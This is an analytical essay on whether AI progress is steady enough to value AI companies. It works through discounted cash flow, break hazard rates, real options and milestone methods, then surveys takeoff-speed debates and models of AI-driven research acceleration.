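# Whether AI progress is steady enough for AI products to be valued in economic terms

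## What a valuation assumes, and what a stable period would mean

Some analysts value AI companies at more than a trillion dollars by forecasting their business ten years ahead. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) values Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, this way. Others, including Phalippou (2026) in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubt that anyone has the evidence to attach meaningful probabilities to such forecasts.

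Both men are professors of finance, and they agree on the arithmetic. An investor who prices a company has to estimate how much it will earn and for how long. Phalippou allows that reasonable forecasts may be possible for a mature electricity utility. But a better model can displace an AI company's products within months, and some of the people who build those models expect them to remake the economy in which the investor hopes to earn a return. Whether ordinary valuation still works for such a company depends on whether AI progress is regular enough, for long enough, to make an estimate of earnings meaningful.

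### A discounted cash flow, worked through

The standard way to value a business is discounted cash flow, or DCF. The investor forecasts the cash the business will produce each year, marks each amount down for delay and risk, and adds up the results. The discount rate, a yearly percentage, sets the size of the markdown. At 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today, because $100 invested now at 10% would grow to $110 by then. At the same rate, $121 due in two years is also worth $100 today.

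A valuation's detailed forecast stops after three, five or ten years, and one figure, the terminal value, covers all later years. Analysts usually assume that cash grows at a constant rate *g* from then on. If the discount rate *r* is larger than *g*, the terminal value equals the cash from the first year after the forecast divided by (*r* − *g*).

A hypothetical company sells an AI bookkeeping tool. Its owner expects $10 million of cash in the first year, $20 million in the second and $30 million in the third, then growth of 3% a year. The discount rate is 10%. Cash in year 4 would be $30.9 million, and dividing it by 7%, the discount rate minus the growth rate, gives a terminal value of $441.4 million at the end of year 3.

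| | Amount | Divide by | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10m | 1.10 | $9.1m |
| Year 2 | $20m | 1.21 | $16.5m |
| Year 3 | $30m | 1.331 | $22.5m |
| Terminal value | $441.4m | 1.331 | $331.7m |
| Total | | | $379.8m |

The terminal value supplies 87% of the total, and the three years for which the owner has a plan supply only $48 million. The terminal value's share is high partly because the forecast is short, but it can be large even with a longer one. For a utility whose cash already grows at a steady 3%, with the same discount rate and a ten-year forecast, the terminal value still makes up 52%. (Damodaran also looked ten years ahead, to revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and a value today of $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report.) So a large terminal value doesn't prove that a valuation is bad. But the utility's investor has decent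 grounds for thinking that people will want electricity in year eleven, while the bookkeeping company's investor has to believe that customers will still pay for this tool, or for whatever the company sells by then, after many generations of better models.

If sales instead stop after year 3, the company is worth $48 million. If cash keeps growing at 3% until it stops after year 6, the company is worth $108 million. If it stops after year 13, the company is worth $208 million, still only a little over half of the original figure.

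An uneasy investor might instead raise the discount rate. At 15%, the same forecast yields $213 million. This adjustment is crude, and valuers have rules for when to use it. In *Valuing risk and uncertainty in the AI sector*, the valuation expert Lilleyman puts economy-wide risks and the general pace of AI development into the discount rate. The risk that a particular company fails goes into its cash forecast, through scenarios weighted by probability, and the valuer must never count the same risk in both places. A sudden jump in AI is hard to assign to either place, because it would affect the whole sector and also determine which companies survive. Whatever the method, careful people can reach very different valuations. When SpaceX, which had acquired the AI company xAI, listed in June 2026, its share price implied a value of $1.77 trillion, while the research firm Morningstar had published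 a fair value of about $780 billion.

### Speed, regularity and size of effect

Arguments about AI valuations often fail to distinguish three properties of progress. Speed is how much better the systems get in a year. Regularity is how closely each year's gain matches what earlier gains suggested. The size of the effect is how much the economy changes as a result.

Fast progress can suit an investor. If the owner of the bookkeeping company knows that a better model will make the tool obsolete at the end of year 3, the tool is worth $48 million, and building it for $30 million is a good deal. The risk is in misjudging the date. Lilleyman reports a starker case from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Data centres take one to two years to build, so AI companies must commit to computing power well before they earn the revenue to pay for it. A company that plans for tenfold growth a year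 and gets fivefold could go bankrupt, even though fivefold growth is extremely fast. After two years, its revenue would be 25 times the starting level instead of 100 times, and it would owe money for four times the capacity it can sell.

The speed of AI progress also doesn't determine how much the economy changes. The forum post *Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argued that share prices at the time implied a valuable technology, but one no more transformative than the search engine. AI systems could improve quickly and steadily and still have only that much effect if most organisations find it slow and costly to fit them into their work. The other extreme is transformative AI, which would change economic growth at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Either a smooth trend or a jump could lead to it.

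### Measuring a jump

The worry that AI progress may not be steady predates the trillion-dollar valuations and did not start with investors. It comes from a debate over whether AI would "take off" suddenly or gradually on its way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That debate mattered strategically because a sudden enough leap might give one company or country a decisive advantage over everyone else.

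*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the arguments by the research group AI Impacts, measures such leaps in years. A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain. In 2007, for example, the ratings of chess programs jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress at once.

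If a measure normally multiplies by *g* each year, an advance that multiplies it by *J* in one step equals log *J* / log *g* years of normal progress. A sixteenfold jump equals four years of progress if the measure doubles every year, but only sixteen months if it doubles every four months. This unit adjusts for the speed of the trend, so it measures only the departure from it. The result still depends on judgment, because someone has to choose the trend line and two people can choose differently.

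By this measure, large jumps are rare. AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years of progress, across all kinds of technology, and knew of several other likely ones, though it had not finished looking. It found no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception, but treated the question as open. The review was written when AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, was recent news, so its count is not evidence about today's language models. The ten-year threshold is also much too high for an investor, because a two-year jump is enough to ruin a tool that has to earn back its cost in eighteen months.

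AI Impacts does not count the moment when something first exists, because every product goes from zero to one on its first day. It argues that a new technology that matters should also change some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This check is useful for valuation because profit is the measure investors care about, and a model can score much higher on a test without any change in profit.

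The harder case is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. AI Impacts notes that this "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look much like one to people living through it. Regular progress isn't enough for a valuation, because an investor could in principle forecast such progress correctly and still find that no product lasted long enough to pay for itself.

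### Three tests for a stable period

Call a stretch of time a stable period if it passes three tests:

1. People can forecast the pace of AI progress over the life of the product they are valuing.
2. The product earns back its development cost before something better or cheaper replaces it.
3. Property, money and competition still work in the way the valuation supposes.

Under the forecasting test, progress must be regular, but it can be fast or slow. How long it must stay regular depends on what is being valued. Someone valuing a subscription service that its maker will rebuild next year needs a one-year forecast. The owner of a data centre needs a forecast covering several years, and estimating a terminal value may require one covering decades. The same calendar year can therefore be part of a stable period for one investor but not for another.

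The second test depends on payback time, which is how long a product must sell before its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) covers its development cost. Suppose the bookkeeping tool cost $45 million to develop and its gross profit equals the cash in the table. That profit totals $30 million by the end of year 2 and reaches $45 million halfway through year 3. If a rival takes all the tool's customers after two years, the owner is left $15 million short, even if the owner predicted this accurately. The rival need not have a better product, because it could charge less. Lilleyman cites Chinese developers that charge about $2 to $3 per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill), while comparable American models cost around $15.

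The third test covers what a spreadsheet leaves out because everyone takes it for granted. A share is worth something only if its owner keeps a legal claim on the profits and the profits still buy things, and the margins in the forecast suppose a certain degree of competition. *Finance and AI Timelines* offers a blunt illustration. Nvidia designs AI chips and leaves their manufacture to other firms, so in a world with AGI, which could design the chips itself, Nvidia would be worthless. That seems too strong to me as a prediction

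Nvidia also sells software and could use the best chip-designing AI itself. Still, AI could transform the economy while the profits go to someone other than today's shareholders.

### OpenAI's warning about money

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expressed this kind of doubt in its own investment documents. When OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019, it said that its paperwork for investors and employees began with notices in big purple boxes, and showed one. The best-known version of the notice, for a later company called OpenAI Global, LLC, describes an investment as high-risk, advises investors to view it "in the spirit of a donation", and says it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

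The two halves of that advice have different dates. The version that names OpenAI Global, LLC can't be older than 28 December 2022, when the company was formed according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). The line about a donation is older. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers asked Musk about a summary of terms that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sent him. *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026) reports that Altman sent it in 2018, while Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* discusses it together with an email of 6 March 2019. Musk testified that he had read only the headline, which was the line about a donation. Neither report quotes anything from the document about money after AGI, so the firm date for that clause is 28 December 2022.

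The notice is best read as a risk warning rather than a forecast. Such warnings protect a company against disappointed investors, and OpenAI had a further reason to give one because its mission came ahead of profit. In 2019, investors signed an agreement accepting that priority, even if they lost their whole stake, and OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if that meant paying them nothing. In return, first-round investors could make up to 100 times their money. A stake that pays either 100 times the investment or nothing breaks even, before any discounting, at a 1% chance of success, so investors could take that bet without a year-by-year cash forecast. TheZvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* puts the line about money beside Altman's remark that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value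 in the universe". Based on those two statements, a share might be a claim on nearly everything or on money that no longer matters much.

OpenAI has since adopted ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement the company announced on 28 October 2025, in which all holders own the same type of traditional stock and gain in proportion as the company's value rises. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive further shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. A tenfold rise by 2040 would require growth of about 16.6% a year, and the warrant is valuable only if shares and money still work then roughly as they do now.

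## How the chance of a sudden break changes a valuation

An owner who knows that a rival will make the bookkeeping tool obsolete at the end of year 3 can still value the tool. Usually, though, nobody knows the date, and the income could stop next month or last for decades. A break is the event that stops the income. A discontinuity in AI progress could cause a break, but so could an ordinary model release that happens to be good at bookkeeping. To value the tool, the owner needs the break's hazard rate, which is the chance per year that it occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet.

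### A break that leaves nothing

Suppose a business earns *C* a year, its income grows at a rate *g*, the discount rate is *r*, and a break with hazard rate *h* would leave it worthless. Write *V* for its value today. Over a very short time *dt*, the owner collects *C dt*. With chance *h dt* the break comes and nothing is left. Otherwise the owner still has the same business, slightly larger, and marks it down slightly for the delay. So:

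*V* = *C dt* + (1 − *r dt*)(1 − *h dt*)(1 + *g dt*)*V*

Multiply out the brackets, drop the terms that contain *dt* more than once (they are negligibly small), and cancel the *V* on each side. What remains is *C* = (*r* + *h* − *g*)*V*, or:

*V* = *C* / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

This holds as long as *r* + *h* is larger than *g*. Lecture notes from Helsinki GSE, a graduate school of economics, derive the version without growth for an innovator that keeps its profits until a new entrant replaces it. In that version, the yearly return on owning the innovation equals its profit minus the expected loss from being replaced.

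Suppose a business earns $10 million a year, its income grows at 4%, and the discount rate is 10%. If no break can happen, the business is worth 10 / 0.06, or about $167 million, and 26% of that value comes from the first five years. With a hazard rate of 20%, it is worth 10 / 0.26, or about $38 million, and 73% comes from the first five years. The share from the first *n* years is 1 − e^(−(*r* + *h* − *g*)*n*), where *r* is the discount rate, *h* the hazard rate and *g* the growth rate. At that hazard rate, the average wait for the break is five years, and the business has about one chance in seven of lasting ten years.

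Including the chance of a break lowers the valuation by more than three quarters, but it also makes the estimate less sensitive to the distant future. Raising the growth rate from 4% to 5% adds $33 million, or 20%, when a break is ruled out, but only $1.5 million, or 4%, when it is included. An investor who fears only that a break would destroy the business can therefore focus mostly on estimating the hazard rate rather than forecasting year eleven. The hazard rate matters a good deal, since the business is worth $63 million at a rate of 10% and $22 million at 40%. It depends on how long products last, and past products offer some evidence on that.

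### A break that pays

Some breaks could make the owner rich, because the company might build the system that displaces everyone else's or own a stake in whoever does. Suppose the owner receives a payoff *M* when the break comes. With a hazard rate *h*, the chance that the break comes between *t* and *t* + *dt* is *h* e^(−*ht*) *dt*. Discounting at rate *r* multiplies the payoff by e^(−*rt*). Integrating the discounted payoff, weighted by that chance, over all future times gives an expected present value of *hM* / (*r* + *h*). At a 10% discount rate and a 20% hazard rate, the payoff is worth two thirds of *M* today.

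| $ million | No break | Break leaves nothing | Break pays 1,000 | Break pays 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income until the break | 167 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Payoff at the break | 0 | 0 | 667 | 6,667 |
| Total | 167 | 38 | 705 | 6,705 |

Ordinary forecasts of customers, prices and costs determine the $38 million value of the income stream. The rest of the valuation depends on *M*, which is usually an average over outcomes that nobody has seen. For example, a payoff of $1,000 million could represent a 1% chance of $100 billion and a 99% chance of nothing. If the chance is really 2%, the total rises from $705 million to $1,372 million. That one-percentage-point difference adds over seventeen times the value of the whole income stream, and there is no record from which to estimate the chance.

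Real valuations are ambiguous in the same way. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, worked backwards from the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. In the paper's reference case, revenue grows from $24 billion to $1.32 trillion in ten years, cash margins rise from −10% to 25%, cash then grows at 2% a year forever, and the discount rate is 15%. Three quarters of the value comes from cash generated after year ten.

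That calculation includes no separate chance of a break. Adding one, with a constant chance each year, changes the result drastically:

| Chance of a break each year | Value if it leaves nothing | Payoff at the break that would restore $852 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $852bn | none needed |
| 5% | $397bn | $1.8 trillion |
| 20% | $52bn | $1.4 trillion |

The chance of a sudden break lowers OpenAI's value more than that of the $10 million business because OpenAI's cash arrives so late. A 15% discount rate may already include some allowance for failure, in which case the table counts part of the risk of a break twice. The same price is consistent with all three rows. An investor who expects steady growth in subscriptions and one who expects most of that business to vanish in an intelligence explosion could both pay $852 billion, so the price doesn't reveal which outcome an investor expects.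 Peterson concedes that the public evidence can't establish what investors expected from AI systems that improve themselves.

Even the meaning of *M* is uncertain, because it counts only what shareholders can keep and spend. OpenAI's warning about money concerned this uncertainty. But some investors might pay more for the payoff than the formula suggests if they hold AI shares as insurance against losing their own income to AI, as in the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

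### Scenarios or a higher discount rate

In the formula for a break that leaves nothing, *h* and *r* have the same effect on the value. An analyst who ignores the break but raises the discount rate from 10% to 30% also gets $38 million. Venture capitalists often raise the discount rate in a similar way to allow for start-ups that will fail.

Damodaran (2016), in *The D(discount) rate is a receptacle for your hopes and fears*, advises against raising the discount rate to account for the chance that a business will end and, like Lilleyman, warns about counting a risk twice. He recommends estimating the probability and consequences of the business ending and putting both into a decision tree. In his slides, he adds that valuers handle continuous risks, such as changes in interest rates, better than discrete ones, such as a regulator rejecting a drug, and that the standard adjustments to discount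 rates suit only continuous risks.

The shortcut gives the same $38 million as the other method only because the hazard rate is constant and the break leaves nothing. Suppose instead that a model due at the end of year 3 has a 50% chance of wiping out the $10 million business, which is safe afterwards. Weighting the two scenarios gives a value today of $97 million, and so does a single discount rate of about 14.3%. If the business survives, it is worth $188 million at the end of year 3, but an analyst who still uses 14.3% will value it at $109 million, because that rate discounts all future cash for a danger that has passed.

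Discount rates can be adjusted for changing risk. *Valuation of Cash Flows with Time-Varying Cessation Risk* (Saha and Malkiel, 2012) derives them from a chance of survival that changes over time. *Discounting in Valuation Litigation* (Donmez and Sandy) describes a simpler method, with different rates for different phases, such as research and commercial sale. Neither method accounts for a break that raises the value of a business. Raising the discount rate on the $10 million business can only push its value below $167 million, so it cannot produce a value of $705 million.

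An investor may want to mark down a valuation for the risk of a break across all of AI, in addition to including the break as a scenario. Damodaran tells diversified investors to ignore risks specific to one company, since bad luck in one holding tends to offset good luck in another, but an AI-wide break could hit many holdings on the same day.

A more detailed model doesn't always forecast better. *Risk-Adjusted Valuation of Agentic-AI Firms*, a 2026 Princeton thesis, used synthetic data for companies that sell AI agents to compare a model that explicitly handles rare disasters with a plain forecasting model. The detailed model gave materially different values for the bad outcomes, but the plain model's 80% and 90% forecast ranges contained the true figures more reliably.

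### The right to wait or stop

The analysis so far assumes a passive owner, but real owners can respond to news by delaying, expanding or abandoning an investment. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to do one of these things. A DCF built on one fixed plan gives that right no value.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers this from the customer's side. A firm can deploy an AI system now, wait a year to see how good the models become, or run a pilot, which costs money and earns nothing yet but teaches the firm how to use AI. Suppose deployment next year will cost $110,000 and bring in either $100,000 or $140,000, with equal odds. Leaving discounting aside, a firm that commits today to deploying next year expects to gain $10,000. A firm that waits will deploy only in the good case, so it expects to gain $15,000. If the two outcomes are instead $60,000 and $180,000,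 the committed firm still expects to gain $10,000, because the average is the same, but the firm that waits expects to gain $35,000.

Uncertainty about progress therefore makes waiting more attractive, and it does the same for pilots. Faster progress can have this effect too. In Tewari's model, better expected models favour waiting over immediate deployment whenever

*k* × *P* > *ρ* × (*k* + *d*)

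Here *k* is the firm's present skill with AI, *P* is the chance that deploying next year will pay, *d* is the skill it would gain by deploying now, and *ρ* is the share of next year's improvement that could be added to a system installed today. With *k* = 1, *d* = 0.2 and *P* = 90%, faster progress strengthens the case for waiting if *ρ* is below 75%. Rapid progress could bring AI sellers more pilots and fewer long contracts, at least where customers find their systems hard to upgrade.

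The model only works if the odds are known, though. If the $180,000 outcome has a 20% chance instead of 50%, waiting is worth $14,000 instead of $35,000. An option also requires a real right to stop, so Anthropic can't treat most of its infrastructure obligations as one. It has at least $518 billion of these obligations over about a decade and must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Reuters report that Peterson cites.

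Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, include the jumps in their model. A firm spends a fixed amount each year on developing AGI, and the cost accumulates with interest, so that $10 million a year at 5% comes to about $130 million after ten years. The profit it could earn by launching the AGI changes in jumps, rising with breakthroughs and falling with backlashes. One such backlash was the Lighthill Report, a critical 1973 British review that helped end a wave of investment in AI. After the launch, the firm's actual profits follow a separate series of jumps.

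The firm shouldn't launch as soon as the expected profits cover the cost, because launching means giving up the option to wait for something better. It should hold out until they reach the cost times *β*/(*β* − 1), where *β* depends on the interest rate and the jumps. If *β* is 2, the profits must be worth twice the cost. How long that takes depends on the average drift of the jumps:

drift = jumps per year × (chance of a breakthrough × its average size − chance of a backlash × its average size)

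Suppose breakthroughs and backlashes are equally large on average. If 60% of jumps are breakthroughs, the drift is positive and the expected wait is finite, but at 50% the drift is zero and the expected wait is infinite. AI research has had only a handful of such jumps in seventy years, so I don't think anyone can tell 50% from 60%.

Gries and Naudé call the effect of more frequent or larger jumps "generally ambiguous", since it depends on whether the good jumps outweigh the bad. They still conclude that AGI will take too long and be too expensive for most private entrepreneurs, which leaves it to governments and very large companies such as Google or Alibaba. That conclusion seems too strong for a model they didn't fit to data. Four years later OpenAI, which had been neither a government nor a company of that size, announced $122 billion of committed funding in a single round, though it's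 still unclear whether the investment will be profitable.

A third approach, by Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, divides a company's future into milestones. For each one, the analyst multiplies the chance of reaching it by the value if the company gets there and discounts the result. The sum of these amounts, minus the initial investment, is the value of the company's AI plans. The worked case is a Swiss start-up that sells software for trading energy, with values in millions of Swiss francs:

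| Milestone | Chance | Value if reached | Years away | Discount rate | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System stable, two pilots starting | 82% | 13.9 | 0.25 | 15% | 11.0 |
| Two paying pilots | 67% | 34.9 | 0.5 | 20% | 21.4 |
| First recurring revenue | 52% | 79.3 | 1 | 25% | 33.0 |
| Ten or more customers, own model in use | 38% | 198.5 | 2 | 30% | 44.6 |

The total is 110 million francs. Subtracting 15 million of investment and adding 5 million for the existing team and technology gives 100 million. Lowering or raising every chance by ten percentage points gives a range of 77 to 123 million. The last milestone accounts for 52% of that range by the paper's figures, although its text gives "more than 60%".

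Two analysts who disagree about the company can now see where they disagree. One might object that the last row counts the risk of failure twice if the 30% discount rate includes it, because the 38% already does. At a 15% discount rate, the milestone would be worth 57 million instead of 44.6 million.

The chances come from experts, who compare the company's options in pairs on criteria such as technical feasibility. The analyst then scales their scores against success rates for comparable projects, but Kurz and colleagues describe those rates as "illustrative priors". They also point out that the resulting valuation exactly matches the 100 million francs at which the company hoped to raise money. I give this match little weight because the inputs came from the company's own plan. The method checks whether the experts' judgements are consistent with one another, but consistent judgements can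 still be wrong.

### Odds that nobody has measured

All three models allow for surprises, but they need to be given the odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds from the rules of a dice game or a long record of similar cases, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for any odds. An insurer faces risk because it can't say which house will burn down this year but knows roughly how many will. The jumps in Gries and Naudé's model are also risk, because their dates are unpredictable but the model takes their frequency and average size as known.

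Drug development is close to what Knight called risk, because companies have decades of records on how many drugs pass each phase of trials. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable records exist for AI milestones. Some AI breaks are still easier to estimate than others. New models replace old products often enough for an investor to roughly estimate the hazard rate from past cases, whereas nobody has observed what shareholders receive after an intelligence explosion.

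There is a good case for assigning probabilities anyway. People who buy or refuse a share are betting on the future, and if they don't write down the odds, those odds can easily be inconsistent. Someone who puts the chance of a break at 30% and the chance of no break at 60% should be willing to accept $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a break, and $60 for one that pays $100 if there isn't. That person would collect $90 and have to pay out $100 whatever happened. Writing the odds down also lets other people criticize them. Lilleyman, who writes about expert evidence in court, suggests that weighted scenarios may be the most honest way to present such a valuation, but grants that experts will argue about the weights.

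The owner often needs only a rough probability. The bookkeeping tool costs $30 million to build and is due to become obsolete at the end of year 3. If a break ended it sooner, it would bring in no cash from that year on. The tool is still worth building if the yearly chance of a break is below about 19%, so the owner doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 12%.

The case against such valuations is strongest for very large payoffs, where Phalippou's objection to putting probabilities on such forecasts applies with full force. Suppose the payoff is $1 billion with a chance of one half, $2 billion with a chance of one quarter, $4 billion with a chance of one eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds $500 million to the expected payoff, so the total grows without limit. Real payoffs must have a ceiling, since no company can collect more money than exists, but the valuation then depends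 on where somebody decides to end the list. The expected payoff is $5 billion if the list stops after ten payoffs and $10 billion if it stops after twenty.

One response is to use a range instead of a single figure. This works tolerably well when a break can only destroy value. A yearly chance of a break between 5% and 40% puts the value of the $10 million business between $22 million and $91 million, which is a wide range but would still stop a buyer from paying $167 million. If the payoff from a break could be anything from nothing to $10 billion, the range runs from $22 million to about $8 billion, and almost any price fits inside it. In that case, it seems more useful to calculate the payoff needed to justify the price. For OpenAI at $852 billion, with a 5% yearly chance of a break and the rest of Peterson's assumptions, the required payoff was $1.8 trillion. An investor can at least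 ask who would pay that much and whether shareholders would be allowed to keep it.

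## What growth models say about gradual and abrupt AI progress

An investor who allows for a break needs to estimate its hazard rate, and a constant rate is only the simplest assumption. Economic growth models give reasons why the chance of a break might be high or low, and why it might change as AI improves.

### Whether the economy would give warning

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the gradual view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual pace. Christiano reasoned that developers would build very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI, and that the weaker systems would already be transforming the economy. People call this a slow takeoff, but it would invalidate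 any ten-year forecast made before it, though investors would have several years of obvious warning.

Faster AI growth gives less warning, even without sudden jumps. The forum discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a calculation in which AI output is simply added to human output, set at 1, and triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total had already grown from about 1.01 to 2. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so Christiano's condition holds. If AI output instead grows fivefold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only a third as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI has added only about a third to the economy, well short of a doubling.

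History mostly fits Christiano's rule. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. Estimates of output in 4,000 BC are rough, so better data might remove these exceptions or reveal others.

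The economist Robin Hanson finds the same history less reassuring. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divides it into a few long stretches of steady growth, in which the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 280 times faster with the change to farming and 60 times faster with the change to industry. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Extending the trend would have produced good forecasts within each stretch but failed completely at each change. Two changes are very few to generalise from, and an investor can't use them to predict when a third will come.

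Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doesn't expect to see signs of this in the economy beforehand. When he and Christiano debated *Takeoff Speeds* online in 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until, within seconds, "everybody falls over dead". He argued that weaker AI systems won't affect the economy much because it absorbs inventions slowly. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when most of the delay is bureaucratic. He also argued that a small technical improvement can have an enormous effect if it crosses a threshold. The first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining, but it wasn't yet useful. Yudkowsky also asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value.

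Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano attributed this to evolution not selecting for usefulness. AI developers will select for it, he argued, so they should find moderately useful systems before extremely useful ones. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was giving up the only example we have in favour of a curve that nobody has observed.

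Both views have some support in 2026. AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from systems that still need people around them, as Christiano would expect, but world output is still growing at an ordinary pace, which fits Yudkowsky's view. If Yudkowsky is right, investors would see a stable period until the break came. The formula for a break that leaves nothing would then apply, but it wouldn't help investors choose between two shares, because both would become worthless.

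In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect the economy to change slowly, but without the sudden ending. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes four stages between a technical advance and its effects. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can be very slow. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

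On this view, property, money and competition could work much as they do now for a long time. AI products may still be hard to value, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A firm might take five years to reorganise its accounts department around the bookkeeping tool, while better models overtake the tool every year. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. They think the technology is easier to forecast than its social effects, and that nobody can know what those effects will be three to five years ahead.

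They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. An investor who can't decide between their view and *AI 2027* should therefore value the two futures separately, because a compromise forecast of moderately fast change everywhere would describe a world that neither side expects.

### When AI improves AI

The main reason to think that gradual progress could become abrupt is that AI can do AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a loop in which AI systems improve software, the better software makes them more capable, and they then find further improvements. Many copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel around the clock if there were enough computing power to run them.

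Economists have a standard equation for research, which fits this loop. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given chip, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^*a* / *S*^*b*

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* is usually below one because researchers get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones.

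Suppose a company doubles its research staff and keeps it at that level. Progress speeds up at first, then slows as the problems get harder. By the time progress returns to its old pace, the software has doubled *a*/*b* times more than it otherwise would have. This ratio is the returns parameter, *q*. If *q* is 1.5, each doubling of research effort eventually produces 1.5 doublings of software quality.

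Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort, so *R* rises in step with *S*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(*a* − *b*)

If *q* is above one, meaning *a* is larger than *b*, each doubling of the software takes less time than the last. If *q* is below one, each doubling takes longer, and if *q* is exactly one, the software doubles at regular intervals forever.

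Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows the month in which the software reaches a given number of doublings if each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the same time, or 20% more.

| Doublings | 20% less time each | Same time each | 20% more time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 29 | 36 | 44 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | 54 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | 59 | 240 | 2,240 |

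If *a* is 0.8, *q* is about 1.67 in the faster case and 0.75 in the slower one. In the faster case, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and the infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. In the slower case, the sum grows without limit, so there is no end date, and the twentieth doubling arrives after about 187 years.

Real software can't improve infinitely, so the equation must fail somewhere before month 60. But an investor would start losing money much earlier. Suppose a rival can displace a product once AI software has doubled twice since the product's launch. In the faster case, a product launched at the start lasts 21.6 months, and one launched in month *t* lasts 0.36 × (60 − *t*) months. If products need 18 months to earn back their cost, only those launched in the first 10 months earn it back. Every later product loses money, even though the equation's curve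 stays smooth for another 50 months. In the slower case, a product launched at the start lasts 26.4 months, and later products last longer still.

AI might also make products cheaper to develop, which would shorten the payback time. Whether owners could still make money would then depend on whether development costs or product lives fell faster.

The curves would also be hard to tell apart early on. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the second doubling ends after 21.6 months and the end date is month 60. If each takes 10% less, the second doubling ends after 22.8 months and the end date is month 120. Telling these two cases apart would require dating the second doubling to within about five weeks, and measures of AI progress are nowhere near that precise.

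The evidence on *q* is thin. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gathers estimates for several kinds of software, including chess programs and image recognition. The estimates fall on both sides of one, with wide margins of error. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled and that the evaluator METR attributed this mostly to AI assistance. The faster pace doesn't show whether *q* is above one, because help from AI would speed up research for a while even if *q* were below one.

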